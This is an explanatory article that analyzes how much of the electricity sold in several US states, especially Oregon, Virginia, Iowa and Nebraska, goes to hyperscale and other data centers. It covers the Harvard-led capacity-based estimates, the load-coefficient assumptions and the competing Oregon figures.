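# The share of state electricity sales that goes to data centers in the United States

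## The finding and what it measures

A data center is a building full of computer servers that store data and run online services, business software and artificial intelligence. The servers run around the clock and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the building needs more electricity for cooling. American data centers are concentrated in a few states. Researchers, utilities and journalists often report data centers' share of a state's electricity sales, which is the electricity that data centers use in a year divided by the electricity that all customers in the state buy.

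*Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026), published by the news site Grist on November 20, 2026, compares the electricity used by hyperscale data centers with each state's electricity sales. Hyperscale data centers are the largest class, and big cloud and internet companies run or rent them. The usage estimates come from a Harvard-led study of 403 of these facilities. The facilities used the equivalent of 18.6 percent of Oregon's 2024 electricity sales, 15.5 percent of Virginia's and 13.1 percent of Iowa's. The share was 10 percent or more in at least four states and about 2 percent nationally. Fortune reprinted the article as *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026).

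The summary line of another reprint, Truthdig's *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest* (2026), gives a higher number for Oregon, "nearly 25 percent," that is not part of this finding. The number comes directly after the sentence about hyperscale facilities in four states, so a reader will naturally take it for Oregon's hyperscale share, which is 18.6 percent in Grist's analysis. Grist's own summary line has only the sentence about the four states. The Oregon number comes from separate work by the consulting firm ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia, who estimated that data centers of all sizes took about 23 percent of the state's electricity in 2025. The two estimates cover different buildings in different years, so both could be right.

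### Which buildings count as hyperscale

People in the industry use the word "hyperscale" loosely. According to Pew Research Center, a hyperscale data center typically has at least 5,000 servers, while an average data center has 2,000 to 5,000 and a small one has 500 to 2,000. The largest hyperscale buildings cover more than a million square feet.

Server counts are rarely public, so the Harvard-led team needed a definition it could apply without inside information. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) required a facility to meet three criteria. Its operator had to be a big cloud or content company, or a colocation company (one that rents out space and power) with such companies as large tenants. Its electrical capacity had to be in the tens of megawatts. Its footprint, checked against aerial images,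 had to resemble the large, repeated modules that these companies build. The team set no minimum floor area because newer AI buildings draw much more power per square meter than older cloud facilities. It excluded cryptocurrency mines.

This definition excludes most of the country's data centers but a smaller share of their electricity use. Pew Research Center cites an industry database of more than 4,000 American data centers, some of them still under development. The study's 403 facilities equal about a tenth of that number. Guidi and colleagues estimate that these facilities used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year, which would be about two-fifths of the roughly 200 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency estimates all American data centers used in 2024. Smaller colocation sites, companies' own server rooms and the hyperscale facilities that the team could not verify account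 for the rest.

### Power, energy and electricity sales

News about data centers mixes units of power and units of energy. Power is the rate at which a building draws electricity at a given moment. It is measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), and one GW is 1,000 MW. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a building that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour. Analysts count the electricity use of states and countries in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a million megawatt-hours.

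Developers announce data centers in megawatts, while utilities report their sales in units of energy, so calculating data centers' share of sales requires converting power to energy. A 40 MW site running at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year would use 350,400 megawatt-hours, or 0.35 TWh. The mean facility capacity (the most power that a site's electrical equipment can deliver, cooling included) in the Harvard-led study was 39.9 MW.

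Data centers draw less power than their equipment allows. For their central estimate, Guidi and colleagues assume that a facility draws 58 percent of its capacity on average over the year, so the 40 MW site uses about 0.20 TWh. Multiplying that by 403 facilities gives the national total of 82 TWh. Other plausible values for the average draw give totals from 68 to 99 TWh, and the state figures change in proportion. Grist's shares are based on the central estimate.

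The denominator of the share is retail electricity sales, the electricity that utilities and other suppliers sell in a year to final customers such as homes, shops, factories and data centers. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects the figures from the suppliers. EIA's *Oregon Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) gives a state total of 59.7 TWh. Of that, 56.5 TWh came from companies that both supply and deliver electricity, and the other 3.2 TWh came from suppliers that sell only the energy and use another company's wires. The state total therefore includes electricity that data centers buy from energy-only suppliers.

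Retail sales exclude line losses, the electricity that turns to heat in the wires between power plant and customer. They also exclude behind-the-meter generation, the power that a customer makes on its own site instead of buying. EIA counts most of this self-supplied power separately as "direct use," which in Oregon was 0.6 TWh in 2024, or about 1 percent of sales.

On-site power matters more to what the share means than it did to the 2024 result. The Harvard-led team worked from the capacity of buildings, so its estimates include all the electricity a facility uses, whatever the source. The sales figures include only what customers bought. If a data center ran entirely on its own gas turbines, its consumption would be counted in the numerator but not in the denominator. Grist's phrase "the equivalent of" is accurate because the 18.6 percent figure compares estimated use with recorded sales,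 and nobody has metered the facilities' purchases and added them up.

### A fraction with two moving parts

A state can have a high share because it has many data centers or because it sells little electricity to anyone else. Guidi and colleagues count 22 hyperscale facilities in Texas, with an estimated use of 4.6 TWh a year, and 26 in Iowa, with about 7 TWh. Texas consumes about 475 TWh a year, more than any other state, while EIA's *Iowa Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) reports retail sales of 54.9 TWh in Iowa. The hyperscale share is therefore about 1 percent in Texas and 13 percent in Iowa.

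Comparing each state's data centers with the other state's electricity sales shows how much of that gap comes from the size of the states. Texas's data centers would use about 8 percent of the electricity sold in Iowa, and Iowa's would use 1.5 percent of the electricity sold in Texas.

The uneven distribution of data centers also explains why the national figure is 2 percent when some state figures are 13 to 19 percent. Four states (Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa) account for more than half of the data center electricity use in the Harvard-led study. Virginia alone has 142 of the 403 facilities and about a quarter of the use. Oregon's facilities use roughly half as much electricity as Virginia's, but they take a larger share of the state's sales because Oregon sells less than half as much electricity as Virginia.

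Nebraska is probably the fourth state at or above Grist's 10 percent line. The study's eight Nebraska facilities use an estimated 3.5 TWh, and EIA's *Nebraska Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) gives state sales of 35.2 TWh. The resulting share is 9.9 percent, and rounding in the 3.5 TWh estimate could account for the difference from 10. Local figures make this plausible. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska utilities dealing with energy growth* reports that data centers took 21 percent of the electricity that the Omaha Public Power District sold in 2024, up from 1 percent in 2018. The district is only one of Nebraska's utilities, so the statewide share is lower.

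Data centers' purchases are also part of total sales, so when they rise, both parts of the fraction rise. If hyperscale use in Oregon doubled from 11 to 22 TWh, all of it bought from suppliers, and everyone else's use stayed the same, total sales would rise from 59.7 to 70.7 TWh. The share would rise from 18 percent to 31 percent instead of doubling to 37 percent. In a state where data centers already account for a large share of sales, growth in that share therefore understates how fast their use is growing. The share can also rise without any new data centers if a paper mill or a smelter closes.

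### Why published shares differ

Published figures differ most because they count different facilities. A federal study summarized by the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) estimated that all U.S. data centers, excluding those for cryptocurrency, used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. That is more than twice the share in the Harvard-led study, even though the federal estimate is for an earlier year and use was growing. Figures of 2 percent and 4 percent most likely differ because the first covers only hyperscale data centers and the second covers the whole industry.

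The choice of year matters because the industry is growing quickly. The facilities in the Harvard-led study operated between May 2024 and April 2025, and Grist compared their electricity use with sales in calendar 2024. EIA's *Historical State Data* (2026) lists October 7, 2026, as the release date for final 2025 figures, six weeks before Grist's article. Using 2024 was sensible, since eight of the study's twelve months fall in that year. The 2025 sales would have included purchases by data centers that opened after the study period, which would have artificially lowered the share in a fast-growing state.

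Analysts also divide by different totals. Some use sales, others consumption (which can include self-supplied power) or generation by power plants in the state. Nationally, the choice makes a modest difference. Guidi and colleagues put their 82 TWh at 1.8 percent of national consumption, which implies a total of about 4,500 TWh. EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026) lists retail sales of 3,874 TWh for 2023. The same 82 TWh is 2.1 percent of those sales, and both percentages round to Grist's "about 2 percent."

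The choice between sales and generation as the total can matter a great deal for single states, because electricity crosses state lines. EIA's *Virginia Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) records sales of 138.0 TWh but generation of 102.7 TWh, and Cardinal News (2026) ranks Virginia second to California as an importer of electricity. Iowa, which has many wind farms, generates much more electricity than it sells in the state. The table applies both totals to the state estimates of Guidi and colleagues.

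| State | Hyperscale use (TWh) | Retail sales, 2024 (TWh) | Share of sales | Generation, 2024 (TWh) | Share of generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 11.0 | 59.7 | 18% | 64.7 | 17% |
| Virginia | 21.0 | 138.0 | 15% | 102.7 | 20% |
| Iowa | 7.0 | 54.9 | 13% | 70.5 | 10% |
| Nebraska | 3.5 | 35.2 | 10% | 37.2 | 9% |

Before rounding, the shares of sales for Oregon, Virginia and Iowa are 18.4, 15.2 and 12.7 percent. Each is within half a percentage point of Grist's figure, and rounding in the state estimates or small revisions to the study before publication could explain the differences. Grist's arithmetic is therefore sound, and any serious doubt about its shares must concern the estimates of electricity use.

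Dividing data centers' electricity use by a state's generation instead of its sales puts Virginia first and Oregon second. Both measures are valid. Generation is the better choice for comparing data centers' use with the output of the state's own power plants. Most arguments about who should pay for the grid depend on how large data centers are among the state's customers, which is better measured by their share of sales.

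National comparisons of the states most often use total electricity consumption as the denominator. One widely quoted ranking comes from EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, which estimated data centers' share of consumption in 44 states in 2023, according to Quartz. EPRI's ranking and Grist's cover different facilities and years and use different denominators, so a difference between their figures for a state does not by itself show that the state's data centers have grown.

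## Estimates built from maps, satellite images and power capacity

No public source records how much electricity individual American data centers use. *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026) reports that there was also no authoritative public list of hyperscale facilities when the Harvard-led team began its work. The team therefore based its estimate on each building's location, size and power capacity, which outsiders can sometimes obtain. It then assumed an average load, calculated each building's annual electricity use and added up the results.

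*Nature Sustainability* published the study on November 16, 2026. A preprint from June 2026 explains the method at length. The preprint's national range and main state totals for electricity match those in Dominici's account of the published paper.

In a similar earlier study with less data, Siddik and colleagues estimated from floor space that American hyperscale data centers used 22.85 TWh in 2018. Guidi and colleagues' central estimate of total use is 82 TWh, 3.6 times as high. Some of that increase could come from the change in method.

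### From 675 listings to 403 buildings

The starting point was a list of 675 hyperscale data centers from Baxtel, a data center information company. Baxtel gathers its information from news reports, satellite images, operators and facility audits. The list included names and addresses for all 675, but power capacity for only 397 and floor area for only 392.

The team converted each address to a point on a rooftop or land parcel and checked whether the point fell inside a building outline on OpenStreetMap, a free online map. The team used the map's March 2024 release, which outlines more than 64 million American buildings. They then examined aerial and satellite images of each match for the repeated modules typical of hyperscale sites and for visible electrical equipment. The final sample has 403 facilities.

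A facility could be left out for reasons unrelated to its size or use. Guidi and colleagues mention missing address points, outdated images, addresses that lead to a different building on the same campus, and construction too recent to appear on the maps. Recent construction probably affects fast-growing states most.

Baxtel had capacity figures for 397 of its 675 facilities, and the final sample also includes 397 facilities with reported capacity. So every facility with a capacity figure seems to have passed the check, and the 272 that dropped out had none. The preprint suggests that missing smaller facilities has little effect on the totals. That may be right, but nobody can confirm that the missing facilities are small without their capacity figures.

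For the six facilities in the sample without a capacity figure, the team used a machine-learning model that predicts capacity from floor area, climate and grid region. In repeated tests on facilities with known capacity, the model was off by about 10 MW on average, a large error when the average facility has 39.9 MW. The error has little effect on the national total, which falls only from 81.8 to 81.0 TWh without those six facilities.

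The reported capacities matter far more. As a rough check, the team divided capacity by floor area and got an average of about 1,600 watts per square meter, close to the 1,743 watts in a Goldman Sachs report. This check could reveal capacities that were several times too high, but not an error of 10 or 20 percent.

### From capacity to electricity use

The formula for each facility is:

annual electricity use = facility capacity × 8,760 hours × load coefficient

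The load coefficient is the fraction of a facility's capacity that it draws on average over the year, and it is 0.58 in the central estimate. The 403 facilities have a combined capacity of about 16.1 GW, so at full load all year they would use about 141 TWh.

Since nobody outside the companies knows the real coefficient for each building, Guidi and colleagues calculated the total with four different values.

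| Load coefficient | Basis | National total (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Conventional servers, in buildings designed for the servers' rated maximum power | 67.7 |
| 0.58 | Conventional servers, in buildings designed for the servers' measured maximum power | 81.8 |
| 0.663 | Average load of the servers alone, applied to the whole building | 93.5 |
| 0.70 | Buildings with a lot of AI training | 98.6 |

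The value of 0.663 is the average share of full power that hyperscale servers draw. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimate that these servers run at full power 48.8 percent of the time and sit idle the other 51.2 percent, when they draw 34.2 percent of full power. The average is therefore 0.488 × 1 + 0.512 × 0.342, or 0.663.

The 0.663 figure describes servers, and a building has more electrical capacity than its servers normally need. Engineers design for the hottest days, when cooling takes the most power, and add a safety margin and room for more servers. On average, a building therefore draws a smaller fraction of its capacity than its servers do of theirs. Guidi and colleagues say that applying 0.663 to whole buildings probably overstates their electricity use. They kept it mainly to allow comparison with earlier work.

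The values of 0.48 and 0.58 come from modeling by Newkirk and colleagues, who traced the flow of power through a data center. The values differ because engineers can size a building for its servers' rated maximum power or for the most the servers draw in tests, which is about 85 percent of the rated maximum. A building sized for the rated maximum has more spare capacity, so on average it uses a smaller fraction of its capacity.

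For facilities that train AI models, the same modeling gives coefficients of about 0.62 to 0.75, depending on the design. The team's high value of 0.70 falls within that range. The total calculated with it assumes that all 403 facilities ran like AI training centers, which is unlikely. According to the preprint, public evidence suggests that specialized AI facilities were still relatively few.

### Why 0.58 is the central value

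Guidi and colleagues chose 0.58 because it fits the power-flow modeling and a second calculation of their own. The second calculation uses power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.3 means that cooling and other overhead add 30 percent to what the computers use.

The team first recalculated the servers' average load as a fraction of their measured maximum instead of their rated maximum, which gives about 0.59. It then multiplied this figure by a typical PUE for the local climate and divided by 1.30 to allow for spare capacity in the building. In PJM, the grid region that covers Virginia and Ohio, the PUE is 1.32, so the coefficient is 0.59 × 1.32 ÷ 1.30, or 0.60. The coefficient averages 0.59 across eight grid regions, almost the same as the central value.

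The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the second calculation, which the preprint describes as independent, uses the same Berkeley Lab figures for busy and idle servers that produced 0.663. It also uses the 85 percent ratio from the kind of server modeling that produced 0.58. The team chose the allowance of 1.30 as an illustration, and an allowance of 1.20 would give an average coefficient of 0.64. The team states that 0.58 is not a measurement of any facility.

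In an earlier draft of the study, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues applied a coefficient of 0.663 to the same number of facilities and got 93.66 TWh. They later changed the coefficient to 0.58, which lowered the national total by about an eighth. With the old value, Grist's share for Oregon would have been 21.3 percent instead of 18.6 percent.

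### Results by state

The preprint lists the ten states whose hyperscale data centers cause the most carbon dioxide emissions. The table below ranks them by electricity use.

| State | Facilities | Electricity use (TWh) | Average per facility (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 142 | 21.0 | 0.15 |
| Oregon | 56 | 11.0 | 0.20 |
| Ohio | 38 | 9.0 | 0.23 |
| Iowa | 26 | 7.0 | 0.27 |
| Texas | 22 | 4.6 | 0.21 |
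| Nebraska | 8 | 3.5 | 0.44 |
| Arizona | 12 | 3.2 | 0.27 |
| Oklahoma | 8 | 2.9 | 0.36 |
| Illinois | 8 | 2.3 | 0.29 |
| Wyoming | 2 | 1.2 | 0.61 |

Facility counts are a poor guide to electricity use. Virginia has almost 18 times as many data centers as Nebraska, but they use only six times as much electricity, because the average Nebraska facility uses about three times as much as the average Virginia one.

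The figures for the four largest users all end in ".0", which suggests that the team rounded them to whole numbers. Dividing each state's carbon emissions in the preprint by its emissions per unit of electricity gives a more precise estimate of its data centers' electricity use, about 21.5 TWh for Virginia, 11.1 for Oregon and 7.1 for Iowa. Grist's shares imply nearly the same amounts (21.4, 11.1 and 7.2 TWh), and OPB's *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one US state* (2026) also gives 11.1 TWh for Oregon. Rounding therefore explains most of the small gaps between Grist's shares and those calculated from the preprint's table.

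The carbon estimates fell substantially before publication. The preprint's central estimate was about 45 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, while Dominici gives 25.7 million for the published paper, with a range of 21 to 31 million. Electricity use stayed the same, so the shares of electricity sales are unaffected. The drop came from emissions per kilowatt-hour, which fell from 545 grams to about 314. Oregon's emissions fell from 4.9 million tons in the preprint to 1.3 million in OPB's report on the published study.

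### How much the shares depend on the load coefficient

The next table shows Grist's shares for Oregon, Virginia and Iowa, and a share of 10.0 percent for Nebraska, scaled to each of the four coefficients. The next part explains the Nebraska share.

| State | 0.48 | 0.58 (central) | 0.663 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 15.4% | 18.6% | 21.3% | 22.4% |
| Virginia | 12.8% | 15.5% | 17.7% | 18.7% |
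| Iowa | 10.8% | 13.1% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Nebraska | 8.3% | 10.0% | 11.4% | 12.1% |

Oregon, Virginia and Iowa stay above 10 percent in every case. Iowa would fall below 10 percent only if the coefficient were under about 0.44, and Oregon only if it were under about 0.31. The finding that hyperscale data centers use more than a tenth of the electricity sold in these three states is therefore much more certain than their exact shares.

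The states rank in the same order in every column of this table only because each column applies the same coefficient to all of them. If the coefficient averaged 0.70 for Virginia's facilities and 0.58 for Oregon's, their shares would be almost equal, at 18.7 and 18.6 percent.

### The fourth state

Nebraska is almost certainly the fourth state to reach Aldern's 10 percent threshold, though only just. The preprint's rounded figure of 3.5 TWh gives a share of 9.9 percent, so whether Nebraska reaches 10 percent depends on the unrounded figure.

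The preprint's carbon figures also give the facilities' electricity use in Nebraska. The preprint puts the state's emissions at 2.2, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.1 million tons under its four coefficients, and only a central value very close to 2.60 million tons produces all four after rounding. At the preprint's rate of 738 grams per kilowatt-hour for Nebraska's grid region, the facilities use about 3.52 TWh, or 10.0 percent of the 35.19 TWh of sales that EIA records. The later revision of the carbon estimates does not undermine this calculation, which only reverses the preprint's own arithmetic.

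Data centers would take less than a tenth of electricity sales in each of the other states in the preprint's table. Wyoming has the smallest sales, at 16.8 TWh in EIA's *2023 Total Electric Industry- Sales (Megawatthours)*, and its two facilities would take about 7 percent of that, or under 9 percent with a coefficient of 0.70. Sales in Ohio, Texas, Arizona, Oklahoma and Illinois are far too large for data centers to account for a tenth of them.

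States outside the table are harder to rule out, because data centers in a state with clean power could use a lot of electricity and still not put it in the top ten for emissions. Washington's would need to use about 9 TWh to reach 10 percent. That is more than the 7 TWh used in Iowa, which Guidi and colleagues rank fourth in the country for data center electricity use, so Washington cannot qualify. Nevada would need about 3.8 TWh, Utah 3.3 and New Mexico 2.8. These states could reach those levels and stay out of the table only if their data centers' electricity had much lower emissions than the study's average. This is possible but unlikely, and Grist's wording of "at least four" allows for it.

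With the low coefficient of 0.48, Nebraska's share drops to 8.3 percent and only three states in the table above remain over the threshold. Nebraska's estimate also depends on just eight facilities, each adding about 1.25 percentage points to the state's share in the central case, so wrongly including or omitting one would change the result more than rounding would. Two more facilities of the same average size would keep Nebraska just above 10 percent even in the low case.

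### How much of the industry the sample covers

To see how many hyperscale data centers they had missed, Guidi and colleagues compared their total with figures from the International Energy Agency. The agency estimates that all American data centers use 200 TWh and that hyperscale facilities use about 60 percent of it, or 120 TWh. The 403 facilities account for 56 percent of that 120 TWh with the lowest coefficient, 68 percent with the central one and 82 percent with the highest.

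All four cases use the same list of buildings, and coverage appears to improve across the range only because the team assumes that each building uses more electricity. The agency's figure is also an estimate, and it is uncertain how much of the total belongs to hyperscale facilities.

Another check is to assume that the 272 missing facilities use as much electricity as the average facility in the sample, about 0.20 TWh in the central case. All 675 would then use about 137 TWh, somewhat more than the agency's 120 TWh. The two estimates would match if the missing facilities used about 0.14 TWh each, or 70 percent of the sample average, which would still add up to a substantial amount, about 38 TWh. The missing facilities could be smaller, some might not have been running yet, or Baxtel might have listed some that were not really hyperscale.

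Coverage must also differ from state to state. If the sample had captured only 68 percent of hyperscale use in Oregon, the full hyperscale share would be about 27 percent, which is higher than the 23 percent that ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia estimated for data centers of all sizes in 2025. Either the team found most of Oregon's large facilities or its load coefficient is too high for the state. Correcting every state's share by the national coverage rate would therefore be a mistake.

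### One coefficient for every state

A data center in a hot place needs more electricity for cooling than one in a cool place, and AI training keeps servers busier than many other kinds of work. The team could not tell what kind of work each facility did, so it used the same coefficient for all of them.

Its own PUE calculation gives some idea of how much climate could matter. The coefficients range from 0.54 in two grid regions in the Pacific Northwest to 0.64 in Texas. Using the regional values would change the state shares as follows.

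| State | Regional coefficient | Share with 0.58 | Share with regional coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 0.54 | 18.6% | 17.3% |
| Virginia | 0.60 | 15.5% | 16.0% |
| Iowa | 0.56 | 13.1% | 12.6% |
| Nebraska | 0.58 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Oregon's lead over Virginia shrinks from 3.1 percentage points to 1.3. The real effect of climate is probably smaller, because the calculation assumes the same spare capacity in every region. A building in a hot climate also needs larger cooling equipment, which raises its capacity along with its electricity use, so average draw would be a more similar fraction of capacity across regions.

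The type of computing could make a larger difference. The modeled range for conventional servers is 0.48 to 0.58, while the range for AI training starts at 0.62. The study has no data to distinguish AI training sites from older cloud facilities, so a state with several large AI training sites could use considerably more electricity than the study estimates, and a state with mostly older cloud facilities could use less.

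### Data that outsiders cannot check

The team's contract with its data provider prevents it from releasing facility names, locations or individual capacities. Dominici writes that the code is public, "so anyone can check our work." The public files replace the real facility records with artificial ones, so people can check the calculations but cannot look up a particular building to see whether its listed capacity is right. Eric Bell, a Baxtel employee, is one of the study's authors. The preprint declares no competing interests.

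The study may underestimate some facilities' electricity use. The team treats each of Baxtel's capacity figures as the capacity of the whole facility, including cooling. But data center companies often advertise only the power available to computers, and some of Baxtel's figures may cover only that power.

Without access to individual records, an outsider cannot tell why the two Wyoming facilities appear to have so much power capacity for their size. Their average use of 0.61 TWh implies a capacity of about 120 MW each, and the preprint lists their average floor area as 18,000 square meters. That is more than 6,000 watts per square meter, about four times the average for the whole sample. They might be unusually dense AI facilities, or the capacity figures might cover an entire campus while the floor areas cover only one building.

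The team runs a public online dashboard that shows estimated electricity use by state, county and grid region. In a county where one utility serves nearly all the data centers, someone with that utility's sales records could compare them with the dashboard's estimate.

### A snapshot that ended in April 2025

Many new data centers have opened since the study period ended. Gianluca Guidi, the lead author, said in a news release quoted by OPB that electricity use "could already be substantially larger now in 2026."

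The building outlines come from March 2024, two months before the study period began, so the team could easily have missed buildings that went up later, understating electricity use. The formula uses a full year of operation, or 8,760 hours, for every facility, so it overstates the use of any that opened partway through the year. It can also overstate use at new buildings, because companies fill them with servers gradually and a half-empty building draws much less than 58 percent of its capacity.

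### Undercount or lower bound

In the article that Fortune reprinted, Grist calls the study's electricity estimates "likely undercounts" because the team included only hyperscale facilities it could verify. Guidi and colleagues decline to call their total a lower bound. Missing facilities make the estimate too low, but a load coefficient that is too high would make it too high, and the team cannot show which error is larger. Their earlier draft was less careful and said that hyperscale data centers accounted for "at least 2.10%" of national electricity consumption, a figure that depended on the coefficient of 0.663.

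For the country as a whole, Grist's description is probably right. If the true coefficient were 0.48, the lowest of the four, the 403 facilities would have used 14 TWh less than the central estimate. The 272 missing facilities would offset that if they used an average of 0.05 TWh each, about a quarter of the sample average. The central total would be too high only if the coefficient were wrong by that much and the missing facilities were tiny or mostly not in operation.

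The same argument is less reliable for a single state because the preprint does not show how many of the 272 missing facilities are in each state. Virginia's estimated share very likely understates the electricity used by all data centers, since Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, estimates that they bought 28 percent of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. But if the team found nearly every hyperscale facility in a state, little missing use would offset a coefficient that was too high, and the estimated hyperscale share could exceed the true share.

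## Oregon, where the share rose from about 3 to 23 percent

Oregon has the highest hyperscale share in Grist's comparison. A second group of researchers has estimated the electricity use of the state's data centers from a different list of buildings. Their study covers data centers of all sizes and goes back to 2015, so it provides a check on the Harvard-led estimate and shows how the share grew.

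*Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira, 2026) counts 111 operating data centers with 22.1 million square feet of floor space. Of these, 67 are hyperscale facilities, which have about 71 percent of the space. Companies are planning or building another 32 data centers, 19 of them "wholesale" facilities, whose owners lease large blocks of space and power to major tenants. The consulting firm ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia published the study in September 2026, and the Lemelson Foundation, a Portland nonprofit, paid for it. The study takes no position on whether data centers are good for Oregon.

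Data centers used about 3 percent of Oregon's electricity in 2015 and about 23 percent in 2025, by one team's estimate. Grist reported the estimate in an article that Fortune reprinted as *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). The 2025 figure is a share of retail sales, according to OPB's *Oregon data centers by the numbers* (2026). OPB's headline gives it as "nearly one-quarter," which may be the source of Truthdig's "nearly 25 percent."

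Data centers' electricity use grew even faster than their share. The team estimates that they used 14.0 TWh in 2025, and 23 percent of sales implies a state total of about 61 TWh. Three percent of that total would be 1.8 TWh, and Oregon sold less electricity in 2015, so data centers' use must have grown at least about eightfold. Data centers that opened between 2021 and 2025 have, on average, more than three times the computing power capacity of those that opened between 2010 and 2015.

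### How the researchers estimated electricity use

The 23 percent figure is modeled electricity use divided by total sales. Wirkkala and Ferreira (2026) explained the model on July 31, when they presented preliminary findings to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee, a panel that Governor Tina Kotek set up to recommend regulations. They started from a commercial database, S&P Global's 451 Research, which lists each facility's location, type, size and opening date. It also has data on IT power, the most power that a facility's computing equipment can draw. Their slides convert IT power to annual electricity use in five steps, which amount to this formula:

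annual electricity use = IT power × utilization × PUE × 8,760 hours × load factor

Utilization is the fraction of IT power that a facility actively uses. PUE adds cooling and other overhead. The load factor lowers the result again because equipment does not run at full power every hour of the year.

For example, a facility with 40 MW of IT power, 80 percent utilization, a PUE of 1.2 and a load factor of 0.75 would draw 28.8 MW on average and use about 0.25 TWh a year. These inputs are illustrative, since the slides do not list the ones used to calculate the 14.0 TWh.

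The method resembles that of Guidi and colleagues, a Harvard-led team that also multiplied power capacity from a commercial database by an assumed average load. ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia start from the capacity of the computers and add cooling, while Guidi and colleagues start from the capacity of the whole building. Neither team added up meter readings, so if both assumed too high a load, their results could agree and still be too high.

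The figure for total electricity sales rests on measured data, but the figure for data center use comes from a model and is less certain. The implied sales total of 61 TWh for 2025 is slightly above the 59.7 TWh that EIA recorded for 2024, as expected in a growing state. If combined utilization and load factor were 10 percent lower than the team assumed, data centers would have used 12.6 TWh, or about 21 percent of sales. The true share would be as low as 15 percent only if the model overstated data center use by half.

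The July slides label every result as preliminary, but the 23 percent in the September report matches the July estimate of 14.0 TWh. Wirkkala and colleagues also caution in the report that they did not independently verify all the information they took from private data services and other sources.

Researchers have to model data centers' electricity use because few people outside the companies and their utilities have access to the meter readings. Omelchuck (2026), in *Data Center Overview*, a presentation to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee by a retired industry executive, explains that data center companies often require utilities to keep their power use and rates confidential. At a May meeting, summarized in the committee's *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 4* (2026), Edith Bayer of the Oregon Department of Energy said the state also lacks complete data on data centers'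 installed capacity and pieces information together from several agencies.

The team also projects that data centers will use 24.8 TWh in 2030. Its chart of future shares divides each year's use by the state's total for 2025, which gives about 41 percent for 2030 but leaves data centers' new purchases out of the total. If those purchases were added and everyone else's use stayed at its 2025 level, the share would be about 35 percent.

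### Almost all of the net growth

Wirkkala and colleagues associate data centers with about 96 percent of the growth in Oregon's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025. Such a percentage is the increase in data centers' use divided by the increase in total sales, which is a net figure because some customers buy more while others buy less.

Suppose data centers in a state add 9.6 TWh, homes add 2 TWh and factories cut their use by 1.6 TWh. Total sales rise by 10 TWh, so data centers account for 96 percent of the net growth. But they account for only 83 percent of the 11.6 TWh added by customers who increased their use. If the factories had cut their use by 3 TWh, data centers would account for 112 percent of the net growth.

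Data centers accounted for 96 percent of the growth in Oregon's electricity sales from 2020 to 2025, so all other customers together bought hardly more in 2025 than in 2020. Data centers used 14.0 TWh in 2025, so their use cannot have grown by more than that. The other 4 percent of the growth is therefore at most about 0.6 TWh, or roughly 1 percent of what all other customers buy. Some of those customers could still have bought much more while others bought less.

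The figure is also sensitive to errors in the model. The true share of growth is about 87 percent if the modeled increase is 10 percent too high, and about 107 percent if it is 10 percent too low, which would mean that other customers' use fell. The evidence indicates that data centers caused most of the net increase in sales, but not whether other customers' use rose or fell slightly.

The figure also does not show what would have happened without data centers. More efficient appliances, mild weather or higher electricity prices could have held down other customers' use. A share of sales growth is different from a share of cost growth. Grid planners must build for the hours of highest demand, as Bayer told the committee, and annual sales do not show who used power in those hours.

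### Three estimates for one state

In May 2025, the Sightline Institute, a think tank in the Northwest, gave a much lower estimate of 11 percent for data centers' share of Oregon's electricity. It gave the figure when it released *A Climate Hawks Guide to Northwest Data Centers* (Moore, 2025), which examined the industry's effect on carbon emissions.

| Estimate | Period | Data centers included | Electricity use (TWh) | Share |
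|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Institute | Published May 2025 | All | About 6.6 | 11% |
| Guidi and colleagues, with Grist's share | May 2024 to April 2025 | 56 hyperscale | 11.1 | 18.6% |
| Wirkkala and colleagues | 2025 | 111 of all types | 14.0 | 23% |

The 6.6 TWh in the first row is 11 percent of Oregon's 2024 sales.

Sightline and ECOnorthwest both counted data centers of all types, so the gap between 11 and 23 percent must come from timing or from a disagreement about how much electricity data centers used. Sightline's figure is for 2024 or earlier. Growth from 3 to 23 percent of sales implies that data centers' electricity use rose by an average of about 23 percent a year. At that rate, they would have used about 9.3 TWh in 2023 and 11.4 TWh in 2024, or roughly 16 and 19 percent of sales. Their share would have been near Sightline's 11 percent only in about 2021 or 2022.

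The two estimates conflict unless Sightline's data were several years old. The Harvard-led study supports the higher one, since the 56 hyperscale facilities it covers alone used an estimated 11.1 TWh in the year to April 2025. Sightline's 11 percent was probably too low for Oregon by the time it came out.

The gap between 18.6 and 23 percent is easier to explain, because the studies cover different types of data centers and ECOnorthwest's year is centered eight months later than the Harvard-led team's. If hyperscale use grew at the industry's average rate of 23 percent a year, it would have risen from 11.1 TWh to about 12.7 TWh in calendar 2025. That would leave 1.3 TWh of ECOnorthwest's total for the 44 other data centers and any hyperscale facilities the Harvard-led team missed.

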